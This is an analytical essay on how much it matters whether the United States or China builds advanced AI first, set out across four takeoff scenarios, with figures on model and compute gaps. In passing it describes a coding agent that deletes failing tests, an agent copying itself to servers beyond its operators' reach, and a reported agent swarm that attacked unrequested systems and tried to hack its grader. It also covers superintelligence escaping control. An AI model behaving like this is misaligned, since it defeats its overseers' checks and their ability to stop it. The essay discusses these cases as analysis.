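# How much it matters which country builds advanced AI first, under different takeoff scenarios

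## What does it mean for a country to build advanced AI first?

Politicians, company executives and researchers, many of them American, describe AI development as a race between the United States and China, and some believe that losing it would be a disaster. Others think it would matter little which country built advanced AI first, either because the technology would soon spread to everyone or because nobody would be able to control it. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that AI's influence on geopolitics will depend on how the technology develops. Much of the disagreement comes from differing, often unstated, guesses about that development.

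### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The same AGI could do an accountant's job and a patent lawyer's without being rebuilt in between. Researchers have never agreed on the exact threshold. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score models on ten equally weighted abilities such as reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship model, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the most competent humans as the threshold instead, and note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) reports that it is still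 unclear how to measure general intelligence. Two countries could therefore announce AGI a year apart and each be first by its own definition.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. (Since September 2026 the White House has used "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, which is a different thing.)

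Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives an extreme example of a fast takeoff, in which an American goes to bed with China six months ahead in AI and wakes to find that China has fusion power and starships. A slow takeoff would look more like the spread of electricity, and other countries would have time to copy, buy or steal the leader's technology.

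A fast takeoff would most likely come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. If the first AI that can do this research takes twelve months to build its successor, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before, the next step takes six months, the one after that takes three, and all later generations arrive before the end of the second year. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, the two effects cancel and a new generation arrives every twelve months. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Rendall and colleagues see early signs of the feedback loop in the work that coding agents already do for AI engineers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds it plausible that progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its recent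 pace, or accelerate dramatically, perhaps because AI speeds up AI research.

An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or operators intend, and misaligned if it does not. For example, a coding agent that is told to make a program pass its tests, and deletes the tests that fail, is misaligned on a small scale. Those intentions need not be good, so a superintelligence that faithfully carried out a dictator's orders would count as aligned. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) distinguishes the control problem, which is how to design AI that does what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people whom such AI empowers to use it for the common good. A country's values and institutions bear most directly on the political problem, which arises only if someone has solved the control problem.

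People have control of an AI system if they can still correct or stop it. A company that notices the deleted tests and shuts the agent down still has control, even though the agent is misaligned. It has lost control if the agent has already copied itself to servers that the company cannot reach. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their definition. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses the term more loosely. It counts a chatbot slipping past a guardrail as technically a loss of control, and treats loss of control as a matter of degree, from limited harm through severe but containable damage to permanent catastrophe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could cause people to lose control even if no AI seizes power.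 For example, a government might lose control of its country if its AI-run power grid and payment systems failed together.

The builder of a powerful AI might use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage or to form a singleton. A decisive strategic advantage, as Bostrom defined it in 2014, is an advantage large enough for its holder to achieve world domination if it chooses. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and can control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that no one could thwart it.

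A country with a decisive advantage could use it to create a singleton, but it might not. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use that monopoly, however decisive it was, to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

### First at what?

Companies, rather than countries, build most AI. Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman point out in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026, republished by Kritik Bakis) that the US government neither owns the country's leading laboratories nor decides what they build. For now, "America gets there first" therefore means that a company under American jurisdiction does. The American government may or may not be able to direct that company's system, and another government might be able to steal it.

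It is also unclear what the company must have done to count as first. It might be the first to finish training a model. A laboratory can keep a trained model to itself for months, so outsiders may not know who is first in this sense. In a fast takeoff this could be the sense that matters, because an unreleased model can still work on its own successor. The company might instead be the first to deploy a model to customers, which brings revenue and shows competitors what is possible. Military use involves further delays, because armed forces have to buy a system, test it and work out how to fight with it. A state with the second-best model could complete those steps sooner than a state with the best.

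Finally, a country can be first to spread AI through its economy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that with AGI, as opposed to superintelligence, a state's advantage might come from this rather than from leading in development. The history of earlier technologies fits this view. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Karl Benz and Henry Ford grew rich from early cars, and Mannheim and Detroit still make them, but Toyota matters just as much today and every developed country has cars. It is hard to say which country won the race to develop cars, or what it gained by winning.

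Different countries already lead on different measures. American companies produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, according to Stanford University figures reported by The Next Web (2026). American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion that year, about 23 times China's, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of the same Stanford report. Lynch warns that the comparison leaves out Chinese state funds. China leads in research publications, total patents and installations of industrial robots. Neither country is near the top in everyday use. Generative AI has reached 61% of the population in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates, against 28.3% in the United States, which ranks 24th. None of these figures measures military use, and armed forces say little about it.

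What it means to build advanced AI "first" depends on the kind of takeoff. A column at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects to the race metaphor because it suggests a finish line, with a winner and a loser. That objection is sound if AI develops gradually. But if recursive self-improvement takes off at some threshold, that threshold may be something like a finish line, and a country that reaches it a month ahead could end up years ahead.

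### Four scenarios

The possible futures differ mainly in takeoff speed and controllability. Takeoff speed determines whether a small gap between countries can grow into a large one before the follower catches up. Controllability is whether people can keep the resulting AI doing what they intend. If they cannot, the builder's intentions no longer control what happens next. Combining fast or slow takeoff with controllable or uncontrollable AI gives four scenarios.

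| Scenario | Takeoff | Can people control the AI? | Who holds power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeoff | Usually fast | No | The AI, or nobody |
| Aligned singleton | Fast | Yes | Whoever controls the first superintelligence |
| Multipolar slow takeoff | Slow | Yes, for the most part | Several states with comparable AI |
| Narrow military advantage | Slow, or fast only in some military fields | Yes, for the most part | Several states, one of them better armed for a time |

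In a misaligned takeoff, AI improves beyond human ability and people can no longer correct or stop it. According to Rendall and colleagues, a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy of sovereign states with a hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped control might itself end up at the top. A fast takeoff makes losing control more likely because it leaves less time to find and fix mistakes. A slow takeoff could still end the same way if governments and firms gradually handed decisions over to AI systems and could not take them back.

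An aligned singleton requires a fast takeoff, a controllable AI, a decisive strategic advantage for whoever controls the first superintelligence, and the use of that advantage to keep others from catching up. The misaligned scenario arises under similar conditions. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely rapidly, and that this is also when the theoretical risk of losing control is highest.

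When the takeoff is slow, followers have time to build or copy what the leader has, and the likely result is a multipolar world, in which several states have comparable AI and none dominates. Astral Codex Ten compares AI in this kind of future to the stealth bomber, since America's rivals still had planes, only slightly worse and less stealthy ones. One state may still gain a narrow military advantage, say in cyberattack or in tracking submarines, that changes the outcome of a crisis or a war without letting it dominate the world. For example, AI could spread through dozens of economies over twenty years while one country's armed forces had a real advantage for three of those years.

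Others divide the possibilities differently. In an essay republished by Kritik Bakis, Sullivan and Feldman set out eight worlds based on whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. A RAND report also has eight scenarios, which differ in how centralised AGI development is and in the geopolitical outcome. Sullivan and Feldman's worlds suit an American official choosing among policies such as export controls. They suit the present question less well, because Sullivan and Feldman treat loss of control as a risk to manage within each world rather than using it to distinguish the worlds. To judge whether the builder's nationality matters, it makes more sense to ask first whether the AI can be controlled, since a superintelligence that obeys no government might be equally dangerous whichever government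 funded it.

### The stake

The stake is the difference in how well things turn out if one country rather than another builds the AI first. It depends on whose interests are counted, so it can be large for one government and small for the world. Sullivan and Feldman count an American military and economic advantage over China as part of success, while a Chinese official would presumably count it as a loss. Bostrom's political problem concerns the common good, which is closer to what people mean when they say that the outcome matters for humanity.

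The question of how much it matters which country builds advanced AI first has two parts. The first is how much the AI's origin matters in a given scenario. For example, if there is going to be a singleton, how much better or worse would one run from Washington be than one run from Beijing? The second is whether origin changes which scenario comes about, since one country might take more care over safety than another, or be more likely to turn a lead into domination.

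An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to separate how likely people are to keep control of AI from how good the future would be if they did. Suppose a future in which people lose control scores 0 whichever country built the AI, while a future under control scores 100 if country A was first and 80 if country B was. If the chance of losing control is 50% in either case, the expected score is 50 with A first and 40 with B first, a difference of 10 points in A's favour. If A is a little more reckless, so that its being first raises the chance of losing control to 60%, the expected score with A first also falls to 40. The expected score is then the same whichever country is first, even though a future under control is still better with A first.

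In general, write p(s|A) for the probability of scenario s if A is first, and V(s,A) for the value of that scenario when A is first. The stake is then the sum, over all scenarios, of two terms:

p(s|B) × [V(s,A) − V(s,B)] + [p(s|A) − p(s|B)] × V(s,A)

The two terms correspond to the two questions, in order, and in the example they equal +10 and −10. Showing only that A would make better use of a superintelligence addresses the first term but not the second. The formula also leaves out how the effort to be first can change the odds for everyone, whoever wins.

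### Why the United States and China

Any two countries could be A and B, but the literature nearly always uses the United States and China, mainly because the capacity to build advanced AI is concentrated in those two. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's new AI compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run AI) has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, with both far ahead of every other country. Katzke and Futerman expect that only well-resourced states that control laboratories, data centres and chip factories could mount a superintelligence project. They regard the United States and its allies as uniquely placed to do so, with China as a possible competitor. The allies matter because one Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

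Habit and funding also help explain the focus on the United States and China. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, takes competition "particularly between the United States and China" as its subject. Sullivan and Feldman say they focus on China because it is America's dominant competitor at present, and that their scheme would have to change if others emerged. China's being in second place does not show that it has the same goal, and Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. American authors also tend to ask how much worse a Chinese lead would be than an American one, whereas a reader in Brazil or India might want to know how either compares with a world in which neither country dominates.

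## Who says the race must be won, and why?

American calls to beat China in AI became especially blunt in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). A few days later, President Trump told reporters he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also suggested winning would help with the technology's risks, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said losing the edge to China would be a national security threat.

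These remarks leave out what the winner would gain and why the loser could not catch up. Arguments on these points come mostly from people who build AI or used to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the fullest cases in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought Chinese models were then no better than those of America's second-tier laboratories, but he expected China to catch up by building power plants and data centres faster and by stealing American research.

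Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes Claude, describes two possible futures. In one, the US government tightens its controls on chip exports and stops Chinese laboratories from training on the outputs of American models, and by 2028 American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the government does neither, and Chinese AI is only a few months behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would profit from the policies it recommends.

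Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models, but he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Bauschard (2026) quotes the passage in *The Race to What?* and calls the argument "more asserted than demonstrated". In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

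Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and Amodei give four main reasons for wanting an American lead: military domination, automated repression, control of the rules, and time for safety work. They often combine these reasons, but it is possible to accept one and reject the rest.

### Military domination

1. Superintelligence would squeeze decades of military research into a few years.
2. A country that had it a year or two before its rivals could therefore defeat any of them, even one with nuclear weapons.
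3. China's government would use such power to dominate other countries.
4. So the United States and its allies must get superintelligence first.

For the second step, Aschenbrenner relies on the Gulf War of 1991, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence did a century of military research in ten years, a lead of two or three years would equal one of 20 to 30 years at the old pace. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be enough if AI improved very quickly. He also expects the leader to be able to find an enemy's hidden submarines and sabotage its nuclear forces with mouse-sized drones, though he is guessing about weapons that nobody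 has built.

Aschenbrenner admits he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends. As evidence for the third step, he cites the leadership's record, including its treatment of the Uyghurs and Hong Kong and its threats against Taiwan. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a government can be autocratic at home without being aggressive abroad. Taiwan is the most relevant of Aschenbrenner's examples, but a government that wants an island it regards as its own does not necessarily want to rule the world.

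Anthropic makes a more modest argument, based on its model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic expects armed forces to start using new capabilities like these within weeks. This argument does not depend on a fast takeoff, or even superintelligence, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because a few months' advantage in hacking falls far short of world domination. Amodei's example of military domination is AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that, besides a better model, a country would need minerals, factories, trained engineers and organised military units.

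### Automated repression

1. Dictators have always needed people to spy, police and fight for them, and those people can refuse.
2. AI could do the same work and would never refuse.
3. The Chinese government already uses AI for repression, and would do more with better AI.
4. So Chinese leadership in AI could make dictatorship harsher, more widespread and perhaps permanent.

Aschenbrenner imagines robotic soldiers and police programmed to obey one leader perfectly, ending the risk of a coup or a popular uprising. This could lead to lock-in, the fixing of values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. He says his worry does not depend on American values being better. He does not know what the right values are, so he wants a world in which people can keep correcting their mistakes.

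Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where the security services combine facial recognition, biometric records and communications surveillance, and adds that China sells such technology to other autocrats. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He named AI companies as the next tier of risk because they too would hold a great deal of power.

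The evidence that the Chinese government would use AI in this way is strong, but it is less clear that America could prevent this by being first. A government can watch its own citizens with AI that is capable but not the best in the world. Beijing could still use such systems if it got them eighteen months after Washington. To prevent that, the United States would have to keep the technology from China indefinitely, or use its lead to force political change there. The argument for being first is stronger for people outside China, whose governments might otherwise buy Chinese systems or come under Chinese pressure.

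### Control of rules and standards

1. The countries that build the best AI, and supply it to everyone else, will shape the rules for its use.
2. Democracies would write better rules than autocracies.
3. So democracies must lead.

Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before joining Anthropic, told the Senate that the choice was whether democratic or authoritarian values would set the standard for AI (Chhabra, 2025). Bessent went further, writing that the real threat to AI safety is letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

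This reason has the least to do with being first. Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no finish line, on four fronts: the capability of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It considers capability the most important, but thinks China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, American models are still slightly ahead, but Huawei and Alibaba run inexpensive data centres across much of the developing world, and the United States misses out on much of what Anthropic hoped it would gain.

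The first premise also needs more support than Anthropic gives it. The European Union has written one of the world's most detailed AI laws without having the most capable models, and American companies that want European customers have to comply. A large market can be enough to give a government influence over the rules.

### Time for safety work

1. The developers of superintelligence may need to slow down at a critical moment to make it safe.
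2. They will not slow down if a rival is close behind.
3. American developers would use a long lead more responsibly than Chinese developers would.
4. So the United States needs a long lead.

This reason concerns whether anyone would keep control of AI, whereas the others mostly concern what a country would do with AI it controlled. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a six-month delay in the middle of the takeoff to check that the systems are safe. A country two years ahead could pause that long and still lead, but he thinks a country two months ahead would almost certainly rush on. He expects a narrow victory to be pyrrhic, so his argument supports a long lead but gives little reason to want to win by a few weeks.

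Anthropic cites figures for the third premise. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had disclosed testing whether its models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a US government test, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These results count against the Chinese laboratories, but they mostly concern misuse, and a model that refuses malicious requests can still be misaligned.

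Amodei's evidence on misalignment is mixed. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". But the main example of misalignment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* comes from an American company, OpenAI, whose swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei adds that other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents. American laboratories might still be more careful, but he does not show by how much, and that difference determines how far an American lead would reduce the risk.

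### How the idea reached Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was in trouble over its handling of personal data, warned the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would put America behind China.

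Defence contractors used the same argument to sell AI to the Pentagon, whose budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called in 2021 for much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration introduced broad controls on chip exports in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Afterwards, some of its senior officials came to believe that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would have lasting dominance.

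In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. Altman had warned of a Chinese Manhattan Project seven years earlier. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI war".

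The Trump administration still wanted to win the race but defined winning differently. Several of its officials doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than Chinese. That definition could justify selling chips to China, as Nvidia wanted, whereas the Biden administration had treated winning as a reason to withhold them. Opponents of regulation also invoked the race. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI plan, and used the need to beat China to argue for policies ranging from building data centres to loosening copyright.

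Transformer shows that many of the people who made the argument stood to gain from it. Shortly after publishing his essays, for example, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that came to manage more than $1.5 billion. Transformer discloses that its own main funder also paid for two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy. These connections do not make the argument wrong, and companies may sincerely believe something that also makes them money. Their interests also sometimes conflict, since Nvidia and Anthropic want opposite policies on chips. But these interests help explain how "winning" came to justify so many different policies.

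In late September 2026 Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI, saying he would "rather not integrate" because America was "leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). The same day, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments would begin regular talks. Bessent said in November that the talks would cover testing advanced models, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side had committed to slowing down.

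### Is China in the same race?

In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen once China's leaders "woke up" to AGI, but he did not claim that China was already racing to superintelligence. Two years later, China's official plans still give little sign that its leaders have woken up. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of Chinese AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through the country's industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only as something whose "development paths" China will explore.

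Official plans can leave out a government's real aims, so its actions are better evidence of them. Transformer found no concerted attempt to pool China's compute, which a state-led AGI project on the American model would require. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. Anthropic sees the same AI+ policies and emphasis on robots as an attempt to win on adoption. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a country can compete hard for factories and export markets without trying to build superintelligence.

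Robotics is ambiguous evidence. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, the country's only Turing Award winner, believe that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. For them, work on robots could be another route to AGI.

China may also focus on adoption out of necessity, since its laboratories have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. But its response to Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, suggests that the shortage is not the only reason. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the chip to China, and the following month Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials were blocking it. A government that thought it was months from losing a decisive race would probably have taken every chip it could get. However, Reuters soon reported that Beijing had approved some purchases, and the refusal may have been meant to protect Chinese chipmakers,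 which would make sense in a longer race.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government appears to be. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, presented a roadmap to superintelligence that began with AGI and ended with AI that improves itself. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said that they are pursuing AGI, though with much less money than American rivals. Transformer puts Zhipu's total fundraising at about $2 billion, when Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in South-East Asia, beyond the reach of export controls. Companies that do this are clearly trying to keep up.

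Beijing's response to Amodei is better evidence of how it views America than of its own aims. The commerce ministry called his September essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Researchers quoted in the state-owned *Global Times* complained that he wanted China's cooperation while trying to cut off its supply of chips, and one pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. A government would object to such restrictions whether it wanted the chips for superintelligence or for car factories. Rapley adds that Beijing does not intend to let American fears about runaway AI slow it down, but this is also consistent with either aim.

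On this evidence, Rendall and colleagues seem right that China is not yet set on building superintelligence. But Alibaba already has that ambition, and the state could decide to back it. Even then, China might not be able to overtake the United States. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to pull ahead if America slows down misread China's capabilities. If China is not yet racing, the case for an American sprint depends on what Beijing might do later, perhaps in response to an American breakthrough, and on whether it would still have time to catch up.

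## How does takeoff speed change what a lead is worth?

A lead is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. When AI improves slowly, a country six months behind has slightly worse models, but if AI doubled in capability every fortnight, that country's technology would be very different from the leader's. The value of an American lead over China therefore depends on how long the lead is, how fast AI is improving, and how quickly Chinese laboratories can copy what American ones have done.

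### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most recent estimates put the best publicly available Chinese models two to four months behind the best American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time built by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), he found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out.

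The size of the gap also depends on the starting date. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October. Counting from that day would make the gap only 52 days.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of skills such as coding and scientific reasoning. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on it, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (both 53). Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A single release can sharply widen or narrow the gap, so an average over many months is more informative.

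Epoch AI provides such an average with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on this index. Epoch AI had earlier put the gap at three months. This is not quite the same as the gap between China and America, because America also has open-weight models and Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models proprietary. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind on Raschka's measure. A Mozilla report that compared Chinese open-weight models directly with American ones also found a gap of four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

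These figures may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This may be because developers tune their models to the public tests.

The gap also varies by skill. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, and its British counterpart tested the cyberattack skills of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. One of their benchmarks, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can build a working attack from a software vulnerability it is given. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,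 study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. On Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out.

All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and American laboratories may have had a model that could reach a given score well before they released one. The comparisons also measure how long ago America had the capabilities China has now. America's current lead is the time China will take to catch up to where America is today, which will match the past gap only if China keeps pace. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Nobody will know how long that lead was until a Chinese model reaches 368.

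### The gap in compute

America is much further ahead in compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply a ratio of about seven to one in new AI compute. According to an analysis of company plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei will produce 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures don't measure the gap between the countries, because Google and Amazon also make AI chips and Chinese laboratories use many Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's.

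The second figure is an estimate that America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions, as Anthropic wants. It does not measure the present gap.

Such estimates depend heavily on smuggling and trade policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. It would add only about twice as much if Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China one of its better chips. Trump has since allowed some sales.

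The same essay estimates that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years, yet Chinese models are only months behind. This may be partly because several competing companies share America's compute and use much of it to serve customers, so no single model gets the full benefit. Chinese labs also have talented researchers, who can save compute by learning from what others have done.

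### How followers catch up

The easiest way for a follower to catch up is to read published research. In 2017, Google published the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and laboratories everywhere adopted it. Companies now publish less about their best methods, but followers still learn from a rival's success that something can be done, and often roughly how to do it.

A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's better model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this to American models. Anthropic is a competitor as well as an alleged victim, but OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. Anthropic also cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that saves laboratories from building their own sources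 of data. Chinese laboratories also use American models as research assistants, so each American release can speed up Chinese research directly.

A follower can hire the leader's engineers to learn what is neither in papers nor in a model's answers. An engineer who has spent two years on large training runs knows which promising ideas failed, so a new employer can avoid repeating those failures. A spy could steal the same information. Better still for the follower, the spy could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The follower would then have the model without paying to train it, but would still need chips to run it.

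Chips are the hardest thing to copy, so followers buy, rent or smuggle them. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance can reportedly rent banned chips in South-East Asia because American export law covers chip sales but not remote access.

Most of these methods would work poorly in a fast takeoff. Hiring engineers and smuggling servers take months. Distillation requires access to the rival's model, and a company could keep its best model private while using it to develop a successor. Stealing the weights could still close most of the gap overnight. If capability doubled every two weeks, a copy stolen a month ago would be about a quarter as capable as the leader's current model, but the thief could use it to start improving AI independently.

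### What a lead is worth

Suppose two countries follow the same path, one L months behind the other, and AI capability doubles every T months. The leader has had L/T more doublings, so its AI is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower's.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every half month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 64 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 4,096 times |
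| 12 months | 2 times | 16 times | About 17 million times |

A six-month lead is therefore a modest advantage at the slowest of these speeds and a very large one at the fastest. The actual doubling time depends on the measure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, has doubled about every three months since 2024. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every four and a half months through software improvements alone. With those doubling times, a lead of two to four months makes American AI roughly 1.4 to 2.5 times as capable as Chinese AI. If capability doubled every half month, the same lead would make it 16 to 256 times as capable.

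Faster growth raises the ratio because the leader fits more doublings into the same lead, while imitation lowers it by shortening the lead. If growth became twice as fast but China also caught up twice as fast, L and T would both halve and the ratio would stay the same. This could happen if Chinese laboratories had good AI researchers of their own, since their work would speed up too. It would be less likely if they were waiting for power plants and chip factories, which take years to build.

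A ratio of 4,096 is also hard to interpret without knowing what is doubling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates this with chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, Elo. But Elo is the logarithm of another measure of strength, and on that measure the same improvement is exponential. A player who scores four times as high as an opponent on the second measure has odds of four to one, and so wins about four games in five. Neither scale is more correct than the other, and there is no agreed scale for general intelligence.

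Even a good measure of AI capability would not measure a country's power. A country whose AI was four times as capable as a rival's would not have four times as many ships or missiles. Its AI might design better ones, but Chan and colleagues point out that experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulation could all slow technological progress, even with superhuman AI.

A small ratio can also matter a great deal. If breaking into a military network requires a certain level of skill, a country whose AI is just above that level can get in, while a rival whose AI is just below it cannot. Whether a large ratio would bring lasting dominance depends on much besides AI, including the rival's nuclear weapons.

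### Could progress speed up that much?

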